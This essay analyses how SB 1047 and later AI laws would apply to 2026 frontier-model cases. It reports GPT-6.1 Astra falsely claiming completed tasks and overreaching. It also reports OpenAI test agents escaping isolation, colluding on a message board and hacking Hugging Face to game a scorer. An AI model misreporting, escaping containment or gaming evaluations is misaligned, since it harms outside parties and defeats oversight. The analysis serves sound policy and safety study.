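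Neither fault is a critical harm. If an agent falsely reports that it has backed up a folder, the user may lose some work. The faults are much more serious in a model that can also break into computer systems, because it might attack something its user never mentioned and then conceal the attack. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If GPT-6.1 Astra had similar skills, its dishonesty and overreach would have increased the risk of the bill's third kind of critical harm, in which a model does enormous damage while acting with limited human oversight.

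That still does not show that the risk was unreasonable. The two faults Jain described were regressions, so OpenAI was comparing the model with its predecessor, whereas SB 1047's ban depended on whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A model that is less honest than its predecessor may still have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that is safer than a very dangerous predecessor may still be too dangerous to release. On the public evidence, OpenAI may well have withheld a model that SB 1047 would have let it release with better safeguards.

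The tests Jain described would also have been only part of an assessment under (b)(1), because they measured how the model tended to behave and the bill required an assessment of what it could do. OpenAI would have needed to test whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks too, unless it never used the model in a way that triggered the duties.

Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and when it shipped a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Even with the public launch cancelled, the assessment duty and the release ban would probably have applied if OpenAI's engineers had gone on using GPT-6.1 Astra to write code for products.

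OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A court considering whether another developer should have waited could have inferred from this that holding back a flawed model need not mean giving up its benefits for years. A delay of a month or two is a much lighter burden than abandoning the product.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with weapons that are not novel and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

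SB 1047 did not distinguish between known and new weapons, so a known nerve agent that killed thousands of people would have counted as much as a new virus. The finding about the lower threshold would therefore have mattered more for the assessment duty, and Anthropic could not have met that duty for Mythos 5.2 only by showing that the model was below the higher threshold.

A company may treat a model as having reached a threshold because it cannot rule this out, so that decision alone does not show that Opus 5.5 was "reasonably capable" of enabling mass casualties. Much of the information about known weapons is also public, so the developer would have had to measure how much the model added to it. But the developer had little to gain from arguing that the model fell short of this standard. Concluding that the model met it would not have prohibited release, and a developer that wrongly concluded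 otherwise might have neglected its safeguards.

If the answer was yes, compliance would have depended mainly on those safeguards. The remaining risks included users bypassing the filters and thieves stealing the model's weights. Anthropic would have had a good case under (b) if it had tested its filters against skilled attackers, monitored accounts and secured the weights well. Whether it also satisfied (c) would have depended on how likely those protections were to fail. The finding about novel weapons would have helped here. A new pathogen could kill far more people than a known poison, so evidence that a model cannot help create such a pathogen lowers the worst plausible loss, even if it does not change the chance of a smaller attack.

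In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi agreed with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that the company's tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The assessment duty applied to finished models, so developers did not have to predict the abilities of the next one. His doubt would have mattered more if a developer had reused old results for a new model, or let its engineers use the new model before completing the tests.

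### A right answer based on weak evidence

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk of harm from *misalignment*, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

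METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but it thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

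SB 1047's ban on release depended on the risk itself, so a developer in this position would not have violated it by giving poor reasons if its model was in fact safe enough. To prove a violation in court, the Attorney General would have needed evidence that the risk was unreasonable, and METR's best guess suggested that it was not.

The duties under (b) would have been harder to satisfy. The considerations for judging reasonable care included the quality and rigour of an investigation, and a method that would give a reassuring result whether or not the model was dangerous is not rigorous. Weak monitoring could also have counted as a failure to install appropriate safeguards. The developer could have replied that a model with limited capabilities needs less monitoring, which is a good argument if the developer had tested those capabilities well.

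It could also have argued that METR was using a stricter standard than the law. A developer needs more evidence to rule something out confidently than to show reasonable care, especially since the legislature had deliberately dropped "reasonable assurance". Other companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety evidence before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this evidence would form a *safety case*, the kind of full, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI described this as an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

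A court would probably have excused gaps in a developer's evidence that nobody knew how to fill, but been stricter about gaps the developer could have closed, such as poor monitoring or a public report that left out unfavourable examples. If the weak evidence had led to no harm or imminent danger, the state could have sought an injunction requiring better tests or monitoring, but not a civil penalty.

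Even a lenient court should not have let the developer rely on the same conclusion for long. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, the same reasoning may not hold for a more capable successor. The developer would then have needed better evidence about its safeguards or the model's aims, and it would have known from METR's review that its existing methods might not provide this.

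### "Acceptable" risk and "reasonable" risk

A company decides for itself what risk is acceptable, and it can change its mind. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Rewriting rules just as a model approaches their limit looks suspicious, but experience can also expose real faults in a policy, and OpenAI was adding precautions at the time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, and that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

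SB 1047 would have allowed a developer to revise its protocol, but only by a procedure described in the protocol. Loosening the protocol would not have made it lawful to release a model with an unreasonable risk. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy within 30 days of any material change, and courts could then have compared the old and new versions and asked why the developer made the change.

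Competition is the main reason to expect companies and courts to disagree. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed for this pressure by letting the company relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change, find that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

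The two standards can conflict. In an invented example, a company could delay a model by three months to improve its filters. The delay would reduce expected harm to the public by $100 million but cost the company $300 million in sales. Most of those customers would buy a similar model from a rival, so the public as a whole would lose only $40 million in benefits. The company has a strong commercial reason to release the model now, but a court weighing everyone's gains and losses would favour the delay, because sales that move to a rival are not a loss to society.

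Companies sometimes give a less selfish reason for keeping up, which is that if careful developers slow down and careless ones do not, the careless ones may end up with the most powerful models. This could be true, but a court would have been wary of it as a defence, since every developer can describe itself as careful. It is also a better argument for common rules than for a risky release. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in September 2026 in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI has also said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. SB 1047 would have partly addressed the same problem, because a company that delayed a dangerous model would have known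 that any rival subject to the bill had to meet the same standard for release.

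## How would the duties have applied to OpenAI's July 2026 testing incident?

In July 2026, AI agents got out of an OpenAI testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not released the main model involved and did not plan to. How the duties would have applied therefore depends on what SB 1047 would have required of a company that was still testing a model.

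### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it. OpenAI said in an August technical report that it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet.

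That isolation failed on 8 July, when agents began exploiting a flaw in a software service they shared. From 11 to 13 July, they ran commands inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

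Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and agents with those tasks had been looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Its figures are approximate because the researchers used often unreliable AI tools to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

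OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared software service. Staff took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

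### Would the test have been exempt?

Assuming both models were large enough to be covered models, the assessment duty and the release ban would not have applied if OpenAI was using them only for training or "reasonable evaluation".

OpenAI could have argued that the exemption depended on its reason for using the models, which was to evaluate them, and that the agents' attack on an outside company did not change this. OpenAI could also have defended switching off the safeguards, since an assessment of what a model can do has to draw out its full ability.

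The Attorney General would have focused on the word "reasonable". By 5 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had seized control of a service inside the test environment. It restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led staff to investigate. OpenAI could have answered that it had blocked every weakness it knew about and that nobody had known about the next one. But it already knew that its agents looked for such flaws and used them.

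If "reasonable" described only the kind of activity, the test would have been exempt. A court that denied the exemption to tests that put outsiders in serious danger would probably have denied it here, at least from 7 July. It would have had less reason to deny it for the earlier runs. The May incidents happened during training, and the exemption for training did not include the word "reasonable", so even a careless training run would have been exempt.

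Losing the exemption would have made little difference to OpenAI's duty to assess GPT-5.6, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 models to customers and would have had to assess them first anyway. The internal model is a harder case, because denying the exemption would have brought back the catch-22 of having to assess a model before testing it. A court might have avoided that by keeping the exemption and relying on the bill's other duties.

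OpenAI might also have lost the exemption by using the internal model for other purposes. The company says a few of its staff used it for internal research. If any of that research went beyond training or evaluating the model itself, OpenAI would have needed to finish its assessment first, no matter how well it had isolated ExploitGym.

### The duties that applied during testing

The most relevant of the duties that applied even to exempt tests was the duty in subdivision (a)(8) to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

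The Attorney General could have pointed to a precaution that OpenAI already had, an automated reviewer that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI offers it to customers of its coding product. After the incident, the company ran the reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. OpenAI could have used the reviewer only to alert staff, without affecting the agents' test scores. The company's later monitoring measures added about 20% in computing overhead, which is small compared with the possible damage from hundreds of skilled hacking agents on the open internet.

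OpenAI could have replied that it had several layers of protection, that the agents got through them using unknown flaws in another company's software, and that nobody had seen an attack like this before. It has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". A jury would have had to take that caveat seriously. However, the discovery on 5 July did not depend on hindsight, and I expect many juries would have found the quick restart careless.

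Other duties in subdivision (a) did not require the Attorney General to prove a risk of catastrophe:

- **Following the protocol.** A developer had to implement its safety and security protocol as written. California now alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. If those policies had been part of an SB 1047 protocol, departing from them would have been a violation.
- **Shutdown.** A developer had to be able to shut down its models promptly. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July. It reported shutting down all work involving the internal model's family by 23 July, but found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The Attorney General could have argued that a company cannot promptly stop a model if it has lost track of some versions. OpenAI could have answered that the duty was to have the ability to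 shut everything down, and that it had chosen to go step by step.
- **Cybersecurity.** This duty fits the facts poorly. It required protection against people who might steal, misuse or unsafely modify a model, whereas here the model carried out the attack.

### How close was it to a critical harm?

The incident did not cause a critical harm, because the reported damage was far too small. Hugging Face probably was not critical infrastructure, because the bill limited that term to systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in California.

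But the bill's third kind of critical harm did not require an attack on infrastructure. It covered conduct by a model with limited human oversight that would be a crime if a person did it. The agents acted without human direction, and a person who knowingly broke into the same systems would probably have committed a crime. The incident fell short of this definition mainly because the damage was too small.

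It is much less certain that the tests created an unreasonable risk of damage on that scale. METR found that the agents were trying to understand a scorer and attacked Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold useful material. OpenAI could have argued that agents with this motive had no reason to shut down a power grid. The Attorney General could have argued that the same motive might have led them to break into a hospital's network instead, if they had expected to find useful material there, and to disrupt patient care without meaning to. In support, the Attorney General could have cited METR's report that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

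A court would have needed evidence about how far such an attack could have spread and how likely the agents were to choose a more dangerous target. The Hugging Face incident alone might not have been enough. A record of similar incidents would have made a stronger case, particularly if some involved public services.

The duty to report safety incidents had a lower threshold. The bill required developers to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including through a model's autonomous behaviour or a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and announced it the next day. If the 72 hours began on 20 July, a report on 21 July would have been on time.

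The Attorney General could have argued that the reporting period began on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of the software service. A report would then have been due by 8 July, the day the agents got out. OpenAI would have replied that a compromised internal service did not demonstrably increase the risk of a catastrophe. That argument is plausible for a single outage, but less plausible when a model with advanced hacking skills had just defeated one of its controls.

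### Could the state have sought a penalty?

The state might not have needed to prove an imminent threat to public safety, because a violation that caused theft or harm to property would have been enough for a penalty. The agents had copied private code and data, and tampered with another company's systems.

The state would still have had to connect the harm to a particular violation. This would have been fairly easy if the violation was careless isolation, because better isolation could have kept the agents off the internet. It would have been harder if the violation was a failure to report an incident. Even if OpenAI had told the Attorney General about the compromised service on 8 July, the state would probably not have stopped the tests before the attack began three days later.

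The agents arguably posed an imminent threat to public safety, because hundreds of them were attacking outside computers and nobody was controlling what they did next. OpenAI's best reply is that the penalty clause lists harm to property separately, so "public safety" probably meant danger to people, and the agents had attacked a technology company's servers. OpenAI had also stopped the tests by the time the state could have gone to court. A judge could reasonably have decided either way.

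### California's lawsuit

In August 2026, 15 states called on OpenAI to be more open about the incident, according to City & State PA (2026). California opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case rests on two older areas of law: California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community or many people share.

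The Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

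The state and OpenAI disagree about how the company learned of the attack. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says it found the suspicious activity through its own alerts and then contacted Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, its monitoring worked to some extent, but it detected the activity only six days after the attack had ended.

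The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of improperly obtained money or property, and any profits from the violations.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta wrote in a newsletter on 22 November that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety".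 The state's claims are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them as of early December.

### What the state must prove

The table compares the state's two claims with a case under SB 1047.

| | Deception | Public nuisance | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thing to prove | OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people | OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a public right | OpenAI broke a particular duty, such as following its protocol |
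| Does the model's size matter? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the state prove a risk of critical harm? | No | No | For some duties, including reasonable care under (a)(8) |
| Main financial penalty | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | None of its own; the state wants an order to end the danger | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation |

The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people. A company that tested its models just as carelessly but never promised to be careful would be much harder to sue for deception. SB 1047 would have closed that gap by requiring developers to write, publish and follow a safety protocol.

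The nuisance claim comes closer to the bill's idea of unreasonable risk, because California courts weigh the seriousness of an interference against the usefulness of the conduct that caused it. OpenAI could argue that the attack injured one company rather than the public, and that it has since rebuilt its test environment. The state answers that other incidents followed the same pattern and that any computer connected to the internet could be attacked next. The figure of more than 80 incidents matters because repeated losses of control look more like a continuing public danger than a single break-in does, which may be a private injury.

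OpenAI's point about other AI labs would have been more clearly relevant under SB 1047, which would have let courts compare developers' protocols. If every lab had similar trouble containing its agents, that would have helped OpenAI, but it would not have settled whether OpenAI had met its duties.

The state would have obtained evidence more easily. The Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted safety protocol and audit report, and would have received reports of any qualifying incidents without asking. OpenAI might still have argued that many of the incidents were too minor to report.

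The financial penalties also differ. For a covered model trained from scratch, the bill's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been more than $10 million. To reach $10 million at $2,500 per violation, the state would have to prove 4,000 violations against one defendant, or 2,000 against each of the two defendants. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, which would make those totals easier to reach.

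If SB 1047 had become law, California could probably have used it in the same lawsuit. The Unfair Competition Law treats violations of many other statutes as unlawful business practices, and SB 1047 did not limit the use of other laws. Because the bill never became law, a judge who ruled for California would not interpret it, but might explain how securely a company has to isolate dangerous models during tests. That would be useful evidence of what "reasonable evaluation" could have meant.

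Florida's case against OpenAI raises the question of care more directly. According to PPC Land (2026), the state sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims. But the case is about the sale of ChatGPT to the public, including children, so a ruling would show more about the care a company owes when releasing a product than about safe testing.

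## What became of the assessment duty and the release bar in later laws?

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California and New York enacted laws that require the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither state's law now forbids releasing a model because it is too dangerous. New York's legislature passed such a ban in June 2025 but repealed it nine months later. A voluntary European code comes closest to having such a ban.

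### The veto message

Newsom's first objection in his veto message was to the bill's coverage. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". If he was right, that is a reason to apply the assessment duty and the release bar to more models rather than drop them. He did not single out either provision, or complain that "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" was vague.

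Another of his objections concerns the duties more directly. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, whether or not the setting was risky. The developer of a covered model would have had to assess it even if all its customers were florists using it to write emails. This would be a fair criticism of a law about, say, biased hiring decisions, where the danger depends on the use. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because a model that writes a florist's emails may also be able to help someone make a virus.

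Newsom also wanted any solution to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. That could be an argument against the release bar, because nobody yet knew how to measure the limit it set, although he did not make that argument. It is hardly an objection to the assessment duty, which would have produced the kind of evidence he wanted. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

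Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while there was still time to amend it. His main complaint was that the veto left AI companies with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce. Zvi answered in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards and policies mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. This description omits the release bar, but it fits the law California enacted a year later fairly well.

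### The expert report of June 2025

Newsom had promised to work with experts on an alternative. The group he commissioned published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, co-wrote it.

The report advocated a "trust but verify" approach, according to Loring's law firm summary, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Its recommendations emphasised evidence-based policy, transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and thresholds that the state could adapt. These would help officials find out about dangerous models, but none would limit release. The report did not endorse any particular bill, as CDO Magazine noted, so it left open whether California should try a release bar again.

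### What SB 53 kept

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its findings cite the expert report. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

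Each of these companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the company approaches several tasks, including:

- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model reaches them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
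- using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

SB 53 keeps the assessment duty in an indirect form. SB 1047 specified what every developer had to assess, whereas SB 53 lets the company choose the thresholds and the method, then requires it to follow what it wrote. When the company deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The public therefore sees more than it would have under SB 1047, which required detailed test records but did not open them to outsiders. However, a summary does not give enough detail to repeat the tests.

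SB 53 is looser than SB 1047 on internal deployment. It refers only to extensive internal use and does not define "extensively", so a company could probably let a few engineers try a model on production code before finishing its review. But unlike SB 1047, it requires companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

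SB 53 also covers a narrower set of harms than SB 1047 did. It defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. SB 1047 also covered cases where a model gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a criminal gang followed a model's instructions to shut down a power grid, SB 53's definition apparently wouldn't cover the attack, because humans would have been in charge.

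### Breaking a promise and taking a risk

SB 53 has no counterpart to section 22603(c), SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk. A company may instead face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

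Suppose two companies each finish a model that can guide novices through making a dangerous virus, and both know their filters are weak. The first company committed in its framework not to release such a model until skilled testers had failed to get past the filters. The second committed only to have senior staff review the test results and weigh them against the benefits. If both release their models, the first has broken SB 53. The second has probably complied, provided its staff held the review and the company reported the results honestly. It could publish those results as late as the day of release, because the law allows a company to publish its report "concurrently with" deployment.

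That gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 1047 had a similar problem, but its release bar did not depend on what a developer had promised. SB 53 relies more on publicity. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so researchers, customers and rivals can criticize the change. On a literal reading, though, the company could weaken the framework, release a model the next week and explain the change afterwards.

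The only reference to care left in SB 53 is in the legislature's findings, which do not create a duty. Lawmakers wrote there that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. But SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so people injured by the second company's model could still sue for negligence. The company's published test results would be useful evidence that it knew of the danger.

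Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The state's task is easier in one respect than it would have been under SB 1047, because it can seek a penalty for a broken promise before anyone is harmed.

### New York's release bar

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version it passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk ...". It also required them to implement appropriate safeguards against such a risk and record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them.

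This was SB 1047's release bar with several changes. The minimum for a critical harm rose to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. "Deploy" still included a developer's own use of its model, with exceptions much like SB 1047's. The developer had no separate duty to assess the model, but had to implement a safety protocol that described its testing procedure in detail.

The word "create" may also have mattered. SB 1047 barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or enable harm. The New York text was about the risk that the deployment would create, which gives more support to a developer who argues that criminals already have an equally dangerous model.

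New York's lawmakers also addressed misuse more explicitly. Harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. These conditions would have brought much of negligence law into the ban. They might also have badly weakened the ban, since a terrorist attack is rarely a probable consequence of releasing a model, even when it is foreseeable.

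Enforcement would have been stronger than in California. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, without having to show harm or an imminent threat.

### Why New York removed it

Bores argued that the act turned existing promises into law. Many companies had voluntarily committed to writing safety plans, but nothing required the plans to be reasonable or the companies to follow them. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others then agreed to follow the European code. In August 2025, Gounardes and Bores (2025) said in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that these agreements undermined claims that developers could not comply with rules like theirs.

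Critics mainly objected to vague wording. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the legislature had given no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an "unreasonable risk", which left the decision to the Attorney General. It also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, who considered some key definitions too broad or unclear.

The argument about the Attorney General's power is overstated, because a court would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, especially against the New York act. SB 1047 listed considerations for judging reasonable care and provided for yearly state guidance, while the New York act did neither. A developer deciding whether to release a model under the New York act would have had even less idea of which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

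Governor Kathy Hochul made the same complaint in her signing memo, writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature could have made the ban more specific, for example by listing relevant factors or naming tests. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that Hochul instead proposed replacing nearly the whole text with language from SB 53, and that AI companies had been asking for a closer match with California.

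Supporters of the original act blamed lobbying. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway and the trade association Tech:NYC, which both wanted changes to the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and that supporters of the bill had held one too. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations and that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach. None of this proves why Hochul rejected the ban. There was also a legitimate reason to copy SB 53, since a single set of rules for two large states makes compliance cheaper.

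Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, on about 19 March, so the ban may have been in force for a few days, depending on the date its repeal took effect. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's amended text closely follows SB 53 in requiring a framework and summaries of risk assessments, and in penalizing false statements or broken commitments. It is slightly stricter in places, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject and allowing penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement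 covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a company could satisfy this rule however dangerous its model was.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, possibly including further reporting requirements. A court would probably not let the department use that power to restore a release ban the legislature had just repealed. Gounardes said in January 2026 that he accepted the compromise but intended to try to fix the law later.

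### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. A code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. Its chapter on safety, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out a full assessment that a company must complete at least before it puts a model on the market:

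1. Identify the systemic risks from the model.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Decide whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

Companies that sign the code also commit to deciding "whether or not to proceed" with a model's development, release or use based on that judgement, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This connects the assessment to the release decision much more firmly than SB 53 does. After seeing its alarming results, the second company in the earlier example would have to conclude that the risk was acceptable, or add safeguards until it was, before carrying on.

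"Acceptable" is still a different standard from "not unreasonable", because each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria. The code limits that freedom by requiring each signatory to justify its criteria and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. It also states that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, which can require more than reasonable care does. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where there is too little scientific evidence for a complete assessment. Under SB 1047, limited evidence would often have helped the developer, because the state would have had the burden of proof.

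Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The act's own duties are binding, however. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information or access to a model, or by recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives state officials the power to take a model off the market.

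| | Assessment | Safeguards | Release bar | Standard | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (vetoed) | Required before use or release | Reasonable care over appropriate safeguards | Yes | Reasonable care; no unreasonable risk | California Attorney General |
| **SB 53** | As the company's framework describes | As the framework describes | No | The company's own framework; honest statements | California Attorney General |
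| **RAISE, as passed** | Through the required safety protocol | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Yes | No unreasonable risk | New York Attorney General |
| **RAISE, as amended** | As the company's framework describes | As the framework describes | None based on risk | The company's own framework; honest statements | New York Attorney General; Department of Financial Services |
| **EU code** (voluntary) | Full assessment before market release | More safeguards if risk is not acceptable | Company decides whether to proceed, based on its risk judgement | Acceptable risk, by the company's own justified criteria | European Commission, under the AI Act |
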